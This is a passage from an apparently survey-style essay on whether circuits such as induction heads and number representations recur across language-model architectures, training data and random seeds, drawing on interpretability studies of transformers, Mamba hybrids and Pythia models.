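Later experiments show that attention does the retrieval. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with six Mamba layers for every attention layer. The model's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its score on tests of knowledge stayed at about 70%. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled all the attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba models. Accuracy on a retrieval test fell to zero, but keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval.

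*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found the same division of labor with a different method, steering the internal activity of two hybrids. The attention layers had the dominant effect.

Pure Mamba models can retrieve, so a lack of ability in the state-space layers does not fully explain why hybrids retrieve with their attention layers. When both kinds of layer are available, models learn to use the kind that retrieves more precisely. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), Mamba can fail to pick out the requested item even when its state is large enough to hold the information, so memory is not its only limitation. Someone looking for the induction circuit in an unfamiliar hybrid should therefore start with its attention layers, although a pure Mamba model would run a similar computation without them.

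### Similarity before training

Comparisons of overall activity also suggest that architecture makes some difference. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) measured how often two models agree on a given item's nearest neighbor. At the final layer, on one set of items, pairs of transformers agreed 39% of the time and pairs that included Mamba agreed 23% of the time. The gap almost vanished three-quarters of the way through the networks. Even the weakest pair with Mamba agreed at least 35 times as often as expected by chance.

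High agreement of this kind need not come from learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems using centered kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of two networks, with one row per problem and each column shifted to average zero, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

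where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if both networks arrange the problems in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

Trained models scored 0.612 on average, while versions with random weights scored 0.864. A second measure, based on nearest neighbors, gave the same order, with 0.435 for trained models and 0.592 for untrained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that the transformer layout gives networks a similar starting point and that training moves them apart.

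One plausible reason is that random layers mix the tokens of a prompt without changing much about which prompts resemble each other, so two untrained transformers would both place prompts with similar wording close together. The exact size of the gap is less certain. The study also reports that trained models score 0.830 on easy problems and 0.897 on hard ones, so the 0.612 must come from a different average, probably one that includes more of the late layers, where the models diverge.

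As these scores illustrate, high similarity between trained models does not prove that they learned the same things. The proper comparison is with untrained models, and by that standard training did not make these networks more alike overall.

These CKA scores don't show that training makes circuits less alike, because CKA compares the whole activity of a layer and ignores which head produced what. Two networks could both develop an induction head while everything else in them diverged, and their score would fall. Usama and Chang point out this limit. When they disabled attention heads one at a time, disabling the most important head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in some models and only 20% in others, a difference that CKA did not reveal. They attribute the difference to grouped-query attention, but they list Qwen2.5 among the models without it, whereas *Architecture, Not Scale* lists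 Qwen2.5 among those that have it.

Usama and Chang suggest that findings about induction heads should carry over between architectures, because trained models score 0.875 in the layers before their answer stabilizes. But untrained models, which have no induction heads, score almost as high.

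## Training data and task demands

The Mamba and Pythia models whose features matched so closely were trained on the same text. This makes it hard to tell whether the features match because of the shared text or because any good predictor of text has to solve the same problems, whatever text it is trained on.

A training corpus is partly like a common ancestor. Developers reuse the same public text collections, so models from different companies can learn the same accidental features, such as a website's boilerplate. But each network starts training without the resulting traits and acquires them separately, and in this respect the corpus is more like a habitat. Similarly, each flamingo gets its pink color from pigments in its food and turns pale without them, so the color recurs wherever the food does.

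Task demands correspond to the shared problem in an argument from convergent evolution. If nearly all text repeats names and phrases, a network that predicts text well needs some way to copy them, whether it is trained on novels or computer code.

To predict from the corpus that a circuit will recur in an unexamined model, one has to know what text the model was trained on and how its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divided that text. A prediction from the task requires knowing what the model predicts and that it predicts well. The two are hard to separate in language models, because the objective is nearly always to predict the next token and the text determines what that requires. One test is how much the text would have to change before the circuit disappeared. A circuit depends on the corpus if it disappears when developers swap one collection of web pages for another,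 and on the task if it forms in training on any text with repeated phrases.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists shared image statistics, shared tasks and shared architecture as separate explanations for the resemblance between image networks and brains. It proposes holding the data and architecture fixed while varying how conditions change during training.

### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

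Griffiths doubted that a shared function often forces a shared mechanism, but some researchers think hard tasks nearly force one. Cao and Yamins proposed the contravariance principle in 2024 to explain why trained networks come to resemble brains. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) restate the argument roughly as follows.

1. For an architecture of a given size, only some settings of the weights solve a given task.
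2. The harder the task, the fewer and less varied these solutions are.
3. Two networks both solve the same hard task.
4. The two networks are therefore probably similar in important respects.

Huh and colleagues made a related argument in 2024 for the Platonic representation hypothesis. This holds that capable models of different kinds are converging on one representation of the world, because they all learn from the same reality. Their multitask argument concerns the number of tasks. If $R_i$ is the set of representations good enough for task $i$, then a model that can do $N$ tasks needs a representation in

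$$S_N = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_N$$

Adding a task can shrink the set of representations that work for all of a model's tasks, but cannot enlarge it. Models that do more tasks therefore tend to have fewer suitable representations available.

A smaller set of solutions does not guarantee that two networks will be more alike. Suppose training finds design A nine times in ten, and each of ten other designs one time in a hundred. Two networks then match about 81% of the time. Adding a task that A cannot do leaves only the other ten designs, and if those are equally likely, two networks match 10% of the time. The argument therefore also requires that the remaining solutions resemble one another, or that training strongly favor a few of them. Premise 2 of the contravariance argument, that solutions to harder tasks are less varied, includes this requirement, which is the part that needs evidence.

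Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of the principle for pairs of networks with similar layouts. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit's response has a kink at zero. Rotating, stretching or shifting the activity of a whole layer cannot remove a kink. If two networks' activity agrees up to such a change both before and after the kinks, the kinks have to line up, and each unit that matters in one network has a counterpart in the other. The share of units in a layer that match is at least

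$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of active, useful units with which that architecture can solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 900, at least 90% of the units match. If 50 would do, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

Other theorems derive agreement in the earlier layers from agreement at the final layer alone. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergent evolution between networks and brains "is probably inevitable." I think this goes further than the theorems support for large language models, because the guarantee is strong only when a network has few spare units. Language models often have spare components, such as the dozen or more induction heads in some transformers.

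Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the multitask argument on small transformers. The training data came from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The models never saw the coordinates, only questions and answers about cities identified by number. There were seven kinds of question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross.

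Models that were each trained on one kind of question arranged the cities very differently. Distance questions produced thread-like structures and angle questions produced a curved surface, and even models trained on the same task with different seeds varied a good deal. Nearly all of these models answered their questions accurately, so poor performance does not explain the differences. Park then compared models that had no task in common and found that their average CKA similarity was higher when each had learned two tasks instead of one, reaching about 0.85 in the later layers.

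This is good evidence that training on a wider range of tasks can make networks more alike when they have no tasks in common. But all seven tasks were questions about the same map, so a map of the cities is an obvious representation for all of them. Park also used only one architecture, and a high CKA score does not show that two models share circuits.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that two systems represent things alike to the extent that they developed under the same constraints. They reject the idea that all capable systems are heading toward one representation. An organism's Umwelt is the world as it perceives it, given what it can sense and what it needs. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red. For a neural network, the constraints include its architecture, training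 data and objective.

Their main objection is that researchers have sampled narrowly, mostly comparing networks that learned from photographs taken by people, and often from categories that people named. Many of these networks also have layouts inspired by human vision. Such networks would resemble one another, and human brains, even if other kinds of system did not. Powell and Mariscal similarly objected to the *Anolis* lizard example because the lizards had all started from nearly the same kind of body.

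Bosch and colleagues also argue that the differences between systems are too orderly to be the noise or incomplete learning we should see if every good system were approaching the same representation. Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor where humans have three, and many image networks rely on texture to recognize objects, while people rely more on shape. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that larger models with more data will lose such differences. Bosch and colleagues doubt this, because a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still not have human representations.

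Under the hypothesis, some representations may be universal. Animals can detect obstacles by sight, touch or echolocation, so every animal that moves may represent them. Bosch and colleagues attribute such cases to overlapping constraints.

Much of their evidence comes from animals, whose bodies and needs differ far more than those of language models. This evidence counts against the claim that all capable systems converge, but is less informative about whether text predictors do. Both hypotheses suggest that next year's transformer, trained on much the same web pages, will resemble this year's. Their predictions are more likely to differ for networks trained on unfamiliar kinds of data, and Bosch and colleagues recommend studying more of these, including networks that learn from smells or echoes.

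### What in the data produces induction

Researchers can test the role of data in induction more directly by changing the training data and checking whether the ability still appears. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, did this with handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by its label, and then one more character for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times, so the model could look up its label. In the others, the characters were drawn at random. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could also memorize the labels.

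To test whether a model had learned to look labels up, the team showed it two characters that were absent from training and gave them random labels. Transformers did better when more of their training sequences were bursty and when the number of characters to learn rose from 100 to 1,600. They needed both conditions, because with many characters each one is rare and its label is slow to memorize, while burstiness makes looking the label up useful. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters failed the test after training on the same data, and so did transformers trained on data that lacked these conditions.

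In Chan and colleagues' study, most models that became good at looking up labels in context became worse at memorizing them. Models kept both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly like words in natural language. The study measured behavior, not attention heads, so it concerns the demand for copying more than the circuit that performs it.

Later studies used simpler tasks to examine induction heads themselves. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes two of these studies. Reddy treated burstiness as a quantity that could vary continuously and found, as Chan and colleagues had, that an uneven mix of common and rare items matters. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences built from two to eight distinct symbols and kept changing the probabilities of one symbol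 following another, so memorizing them was useless. The models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then counted how often each had appeared, and finally used induction heads to count how often each had followed the current symbol, which gives the best possible predictions for this task.

The data can also determine how general an induction head is. For *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, with one change. In each sequence, certain trigger characters were always followed by a character chosen for that sequence. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer learned a head that worked only for those triggers. When the triggers varied, the head worked for any repeated character. A researcher who tested only the original triggers would find the same behavior in both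 models.

Aoyama and colleagues worked with text closer to what language models read. They trained two-layer transformers with 50 million parameters on text generated from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, and controlled two properties of it. Frequency was how often a token A returned after an earlier A B. Reliability was how often B then followed again. Across 60 models, both mattered, but reliability mattered more than twice as much. Their fitted boundary between models with strong induction heads and those without is approximately

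$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For induction heads to form, B has to follow about 37% of the time if such returns make up a tenth of the text, and about 89% of the time if they make up a hundredth. When B followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often A returned.

In experiments on ordinary web text, induction heads also failed to form when the models processed no more than 16 tokens at a time, or when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair. The survey by Olsson and colleagues left open whether the transformer layout is enough to produce these heads. At least in small models, it is not, because the text also has to repeat itself often and reliably enough.

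Repetition was not sufficient either. In artificial text where each token was independent of the one before, the team's main measure detected no induction heads even at the highest levels of repetition, though other measures showed partial signs of them. The mix of common and rare tokens mattered only near the boundary.

These experiments suggest that induction heads depend on a statistical property that many corpora share, and a study of individual training samples supports this. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated how much each sample contributed to the induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX and XML markup, database entries and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". When the models were retrained, removing the influential samples, at most 10% of the total,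 delayed the formation of the heads, and duplicating the samples sped it up. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

Models trained with and without the influential samples still ended up with comparable induction scores. Induction heads also kept developing when the team ignored a random 95% of the samples while the heads were forming. A corpus without LaTeX or XML would therefore probably still produce induction heads, though perhaps later. Artificial text imitating the samples that mattered most to the smallest model also strengthened the heads in the largest one. All the retrained models came from one family and used one corpus, so the study does not show how much the text could change before the heads failed to form.

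### Number representations, one cause at a time

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, separated the effects of data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer by changing them one at a time. They studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the tokenizer they used. A model starts with a vector for each token, its embedding. If $v(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the strength of a pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers is the squared length of

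$$F_{1/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v(n)\,e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

Researchers call a large value at a particular period a Fourier spike. A spike at period 10, for example, means that the embeddings contain a component that repeats every ten numbers.

Every system examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, several models without ordinary attention, and older word embeddings that learn only from which words occur near one another. A count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, with no network involved. People probably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough to create the pattern.

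The spikes say little about whether a model can use the pattern. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a simple linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, and the remainder after division by 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. They scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

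$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, and the team reports it as a percentage. A kappa of 85% at period 10 means reading the last digit correctly 86.5% of the time.

Researchers trained networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The transformer scored 85 at period 10, and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM scored at chance for every remainder, even though its spike at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

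An embedding can contain a period-10 pattern that a linear classifier can barely use, as a one-number example shows. Let $v(n)$ be 5 times the last digit of $n$ plus $B$ times the number formed by its other digits. For 37, that is $35 + 3B$. If $B$ is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and all those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so dividing lines can separate them. If $B$ is 31, then 7 is at 35, 8 is at 40 and 17 is at 66, and the numbers ending in 7 are scattered among all the others. The best possible linear classifier then gets the last digit right at most 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet the total strength of the period-10 pattern, including its shorter cycles, is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the 5. In the LSTM, too, numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that the pattern was hard to read.

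#### Changing the data

Next, the team trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text. In one, they replaced every number with a random one drawn according to how often each number occurs in the corpus, keeping only the frequencies and no other pattern in how numbers are used. In another, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, which preserved typical sequences of numbers but broke their connection to the surrounding words.

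The other changes did not change the text but restricted what the model could access. Some models could access only short windows of text, and others could never access more than a few numbers together.

| Training condition | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
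| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the same frequencies | About 0 |

The spikes survived every change, including the random numbers, so they depend only on how often each number appears. Several sources contributed to the readable remainders. A model trained on text where no two numbers appeared together still scored 45, so the words around a number carry information about it. Access to other numbers and a longer stretch of text added more. When the team fine-tuned the models on addition, the one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers.

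#### Changing the architecture and optimizer

Trained on the same text, Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, also learned readable remainders, but LSTMs with 4 or 12 layers did not. Adding residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, so that each layer added its result to a running sum as in a transformer, raised its score to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. So a recurrent design does not rule out readable remainders, and much of the LSTM's difficulty came from its lack of residual connections.

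The scores also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments. The transformer scored 85.4 with the Muon optimizer and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet scored 77.8 with Muon and 69.7 with AdamW, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW, scoring 80.1 against 76.7. The spikes looked nearly the same in every case.

#### Changing the task and tokenizer

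Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, which rules out ordinary text as a cause. The numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split each one into chunks of three digits. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the model adds 456 and 800, writes 256 and carries 1, then adds 123, 700 and 1 to get 824. Each chunk of the answer is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000. With either optimizer, these models developed the same spikes, and remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read from the models almost perfectly.

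When the numbers had at most three digits and the sums stayed below 1,000, every number was one token and no sum carried into another token, so the model did not need to calculate remainders. The patterns varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the classifier's scores stayed near chance. The tokenizer made the same difference in a test on six-digit addition, where readable remainders appeared when it split numbers into three-digit chunks but not when it treated most numbers as single tokens.

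The number base also affected which remainders models learned. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while models trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 16, unlike 10 and 15, cannot be written as a product of smaller numbers that share no common factor, so the model cannot split the problem into independent parts.

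Transformers trained on ordinary text and transformers trained only on addition thus reached similar representations by different routes, which is better evidence of convergence than two models trained on the same text could give. The comparison also shows that knowing the task is addition is not enough to predict the representation, because the tokenizer changes the problem the network has to solve.

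#### How the grain changes the answer

Whether the models converged depends on how finely their similarity is described. All of them have a period-10 pattern in their embeddings, but a table of word counts has it too. The corpus is enough to explain the pattern, much as food explains the flamingos' color, so its recurrence is not evidence that the models learned the same thing. On a finer description, a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from the embeddings of the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, but not from those of the plain LSTM.

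Eight publicly available models, with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, all had nearly perfect scores at periods 2, 5 and 10 but differed at periods 3 and 7. At period 7, seven were near chance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84. At period 3, Mamba-2.8B and Llama-3-8B both scored above 99, while Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 48.5 and Llama-3.2-1B scored 34.3, so the scores did not divide neatly by architecture.

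### Which concepts get circuits, and where

Some aspects of a circuit may depend on the task and others on the particular model. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, looked for this difference in two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using Python and Rust.

Wilam wrote prompts that used each of 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as a loop or an import statement, in many settings. For each concept, Wilam kept the neurons that were active in all of its prompts, then removed those that also responded to the keyword outside its grammatical role, such as the word "for" inside a comment. The fraction that remained measures how much of the response is specific to the concept. These sets of neurons are circuits only in a loose sense, because the method does not trace the connections between neurons.

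Concepts ranked similarly in the two models by how specific their circuits were. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical order. But the response was most specific in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28, and in layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32. Each model used roughly the same depth for both languages. A researcher who found a concept's circuit in one model would therefore have a fair idea of whether to look for a specific circuit in the other, but would look in the wrong layers if they assumed the same depth.

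Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get circuits, and the model determines their depth. The evidence for the first part is weaker than this wording suggests. Both models learned from code, and overlap in their training data could be enough to explain why they agree on the ranking. Wilam points out that the ranking also depends on how ambiguous each keyword is. "For" is an ordinary English word, so many of the neurons that respond to a Python loop also respond to the word elsewhere. Wilam's test of whether disabling the neurons impaired the model covered only Qwen on Python, where four of the seven concepts reported gave clear results.

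The study also covers only two models, so it cannot show why their depths differ. Qwen and DeepSeek differ in architecture, training data and random starting weights, and any of these could be responsible. Finding the cause would require models that differ in only one of these respects, like the ones Fu and colleagues trained.

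## The training process

Many different weight settings would work equally well for the same architecture, task and training data, and training brings each network to one of them. Optimization pressure is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some workable solutions much more often than others. If this tendency is strong, it is a separate reason to expect a circuit found in one network to appear in the next.

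### Why training might favor one solution

Most networks learn by a version of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\nabla L_k(w_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the list of weights after $k$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the gradient $\nabla L_k$ measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error on the current batch. The rule uses only information about the error near the current weights, so it can miss an excellent solution if no gradual path leads to it from the starting weights.

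A solution might recur because training leads to it from almost any starting point. It might also recur because it is simple, and many training recipes favor simple solutions by penalizing large weights. Or it might reduce the error early in training, which weakens the pressure to learn a different solution.

In the formula for convergent evolution, $\sum_i p_i q_i$, the architecture and the task determine which designs work, and training influences how probable each one is. Even if a hundred designs would work, two networks will probably match if training nearly always finds the same one. This may answer Griffiths's doubt that a shared function implies a shared mechanism.

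Natural selection has a similar limit, because it can only use variants that development supplies. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, takes the comparison further, and Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes her version of a famous line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she argues that a feature of a trained network may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, or may depend on something that formed earlier, as complex eyes depended on light-sensitive cells. She therefore urges researchers to examine networks during training as well as at the end.

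Saphra says that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, but training adjusts a single network. Mutations arise whether or not they help, while gradient descent calculates a change to each weight that should reduce the loss. Researchers study optimization pressure by repeating the same training with different random seeds.

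### Previous-token heads in 36 models

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens with the same settings. Only the starting weights and the shuffling of the text into batches differed.

Trott used 36 of these models, nine at each of four sizes, to study previous-token heads, the first stage of the induction circuit. Trott gave every model ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid, on average, to the token just before the current one:

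$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} A_{t,\,t-1}$$

The strongest head's score began to rise at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The score's path over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads reached higher scores.

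Some correlation is inevitable, because every curve starts low, rises and levels off. But if the scores jumped straight from zero to their final level, two models that jumped one checkpoint apart would have a correlation of only about 0.86 over Trott's 16 checkpoints. A correlation of 0.99 therefore indicates close agreement in timing.

The heads' positions agreed much less across seeds. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that layers, unlike head numbers, are not arbitrary, so this is a real difference between the networks. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, also found consistent timing but varying layers across seeds of Pythia-14M, in heads that help the model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and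 "friendly lamb".

Trott's experiment shows that when the heads appear does not depend on the random starting weights. It cannot show what the timing does depend on, because all the models shared the same text, basic architecture and training recipe. The recipe might explain part of it. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the learning rate of the Pythia models rises gradually until about step 2,000, so the heads appear during this warm-up, and a different schedule might change when they appear. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so it remains unclear whether they do the same job in every model.

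Despite similar timing, models trained from different seeds often behaved differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared their answers to multiple-choice questions and found that Cohen's kappa for agreement settled at about 0.5. If the four options are equally popular, this means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two of the runs at 410 million parameters also had spikes in error and sudden drops in accuracy.

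### Circuits whose heads change

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed whole circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Models became able to complete a date range with a later year immediately after they developed induction heads, which contribute to that ability.

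The attention heads that perform a task can change during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that function just as a head six layers later took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

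To test whether the algorithm persisted through these changes, the team examined how models complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". One group of heads detects the repeated name, another steers attention away from it, and a third copies the other name. The researchers measured how much of the effect at each stage came from the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and it did not shift dramatically after the circuit had formed. The same stages appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences in which heads detect the repetition.

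Induction heads seem to do the detecting in Pythia-160M. This suggests that *Architecture, Not Scale*, which found no functional induction heads in that model, used a measure that missed them.

There is good evidence that the algorithm is stable on the name task, the only one on which the team ran this test. The list of components in each circuit is less certain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the search method that Tigges and colleagues used with another one. On the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Some of the turnover in components during training may therefore come from the search method.

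Tigges and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes learn skills at similar times because they first learn the skills that are useful most often, and all the Pythia models were trained on the same text. If so, the data explains the timing at least as much as the training process does. The researchers also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms than the simple ones they chose.

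### What has to go right for an induction head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used very small models in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, which let them change the training conditions directly. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a new character from one of the same two classes. The labels changed between sequences, so the model had to look up the right one in the current sequence.

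For a long time, the models picked at random between the two labels in the context and were right half the time, until accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit fixed in their finished form from the start. The results suggested that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token stage, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output.

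A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this produces a long wait. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, each with a target of 1, and let the error be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then increases $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three strengths are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $a$ is 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each part improves slowly until the others work, and then all of them improve quickly.

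Induction heads also formed later when the data had more classes of character, which made the matching slower to learn, or more labels, which made the copying slower to learn. An onset such as 2 billion tokens therefore should not carry over to models trained on very different data.

All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behavior, although one was enough to solve the task. The trained model scored 98% with only the strongest head active, and about 98% with only that head disabled. The researchers then trained the network eight more times from the same starting weights, with a different single head active each time. Every head learned the task, and the fastest was the head that had become strongest in the full network. The researchers suggest that heads race to reduce the error. This is the closest thing in training to competition within a population, but the competing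 heads are parts of one network, and the slower ones remain as backups.

### Skills that fade

Induction heads can also form and later stop supporting in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reused Chan and colleagues' task with fixed character labels, in which a model can either look a label up in the sequence or memorize it. The earlier study had stopped after 500,000 training steps, while the new one trained 12-layer transformers on 1,600 classes, with two seeds, for up to 50 million steps. The models learned to look labels up and then gradually lost the ability, while their error on the training data kept falling.

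More classes and wider networks slowed the decline, but deeper networks did not consistently help. A moderate penalty on large weights worked best, stopping the decline for as long as the researchers trained the networks. They concluded that looking labels up requires smaller weights than memorizing them.

The researchers changed the training rule and kept the architecture, data and task fixed, so their result is more direct evidence for optimization pressure than agreement between seeds is. The finding that the choice of optimizer affects number representations is evidence of the same kind.

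Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaces in-context learning after it fades in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer on 12,800 classes, with two labeled characters before each question. The models ended with a hybrid strategy, in which they had learned which label belonged to each character but gave it only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

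The team swapped the two labels in the sequence to see which strategy dominated. A model that looks up the answer gives the swapped label, and a model that relies on memory gives the original one. Lookup dominated early, the strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then memory dominated.

The second-layer heads barely changed during this switch. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, only versions from the very start of training behaved differently. The first-layer heads, however, switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The induction heads therefore remained but served a different strategy, much as CRY has different jobs in the clocks of flies and mammals. A researcher who looked only at the second layer would miss the change.

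The two strategies compete for the first layer but also help each other. On data that only lookup could solve, the network made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy. They argue that lookup appears when it reduces the error, lies close to the path toward the hybrid strategy, and forms faster than that strategy does. Lookup did not appear in networks that had already learned the hybrid strategy.

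The hybrid strategy eventually replaces lookup because it is slightly better at the task. It compares a character with a fixed label, whereas lookup has to match two different drawings of the same character. When the team made the drawings identical, lookup persisted in both the small networks and 12-layer ones.

These studies did not show that large language models lose in-context learning. Large models may keep it because their training text has many rare words and a few very common ones, which delayed its disappearance in the small models, and because developers often penalize large weights. Still, the experiments show that finding a circuit at one point in training is weak evidence that another model, trained for longer, uses it the same way.

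### What the seed leaves open

The timing and order of development also recur across seeds in tiny models. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters four times, changing the starting weights and batch order. They mapped how strongly each head supported or opposed predictions of different kinds of token. The four maps developed very similarly, and in each one a region for repeated sequences grew as the induction circuit formed. The comparison was mostly visual, and all four models had the same architecture and training data.

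The order in which circuits form during training may depend on more than how often each skill appears in the text. A circuit made of several parts cannot work until its parts do, so any run that forms it has to build them first. Their layers are less constrained. In a deep network, the parts of an induction circuit can be in any layers as long as the previous-token head comes before the induction head.

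Changing the random seed can also lead to a different mechanism. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets. One seed produced a network that was about as accurate on distant pairs as the others, but its specialized attention was in the first layer instead of the second, and its circuit was qualitatively different.

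The difference matters more when the solutions give the same answers on the training task but different answers on other inputs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether transformers could handle sequences longer than any they were trained on. The smallest models never could. At larger sizes, networks that differed only in their seed split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and at still larger sizes most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained only one network of intermediate size could therefore conclude either that such networks learn the general solution or that they do not.

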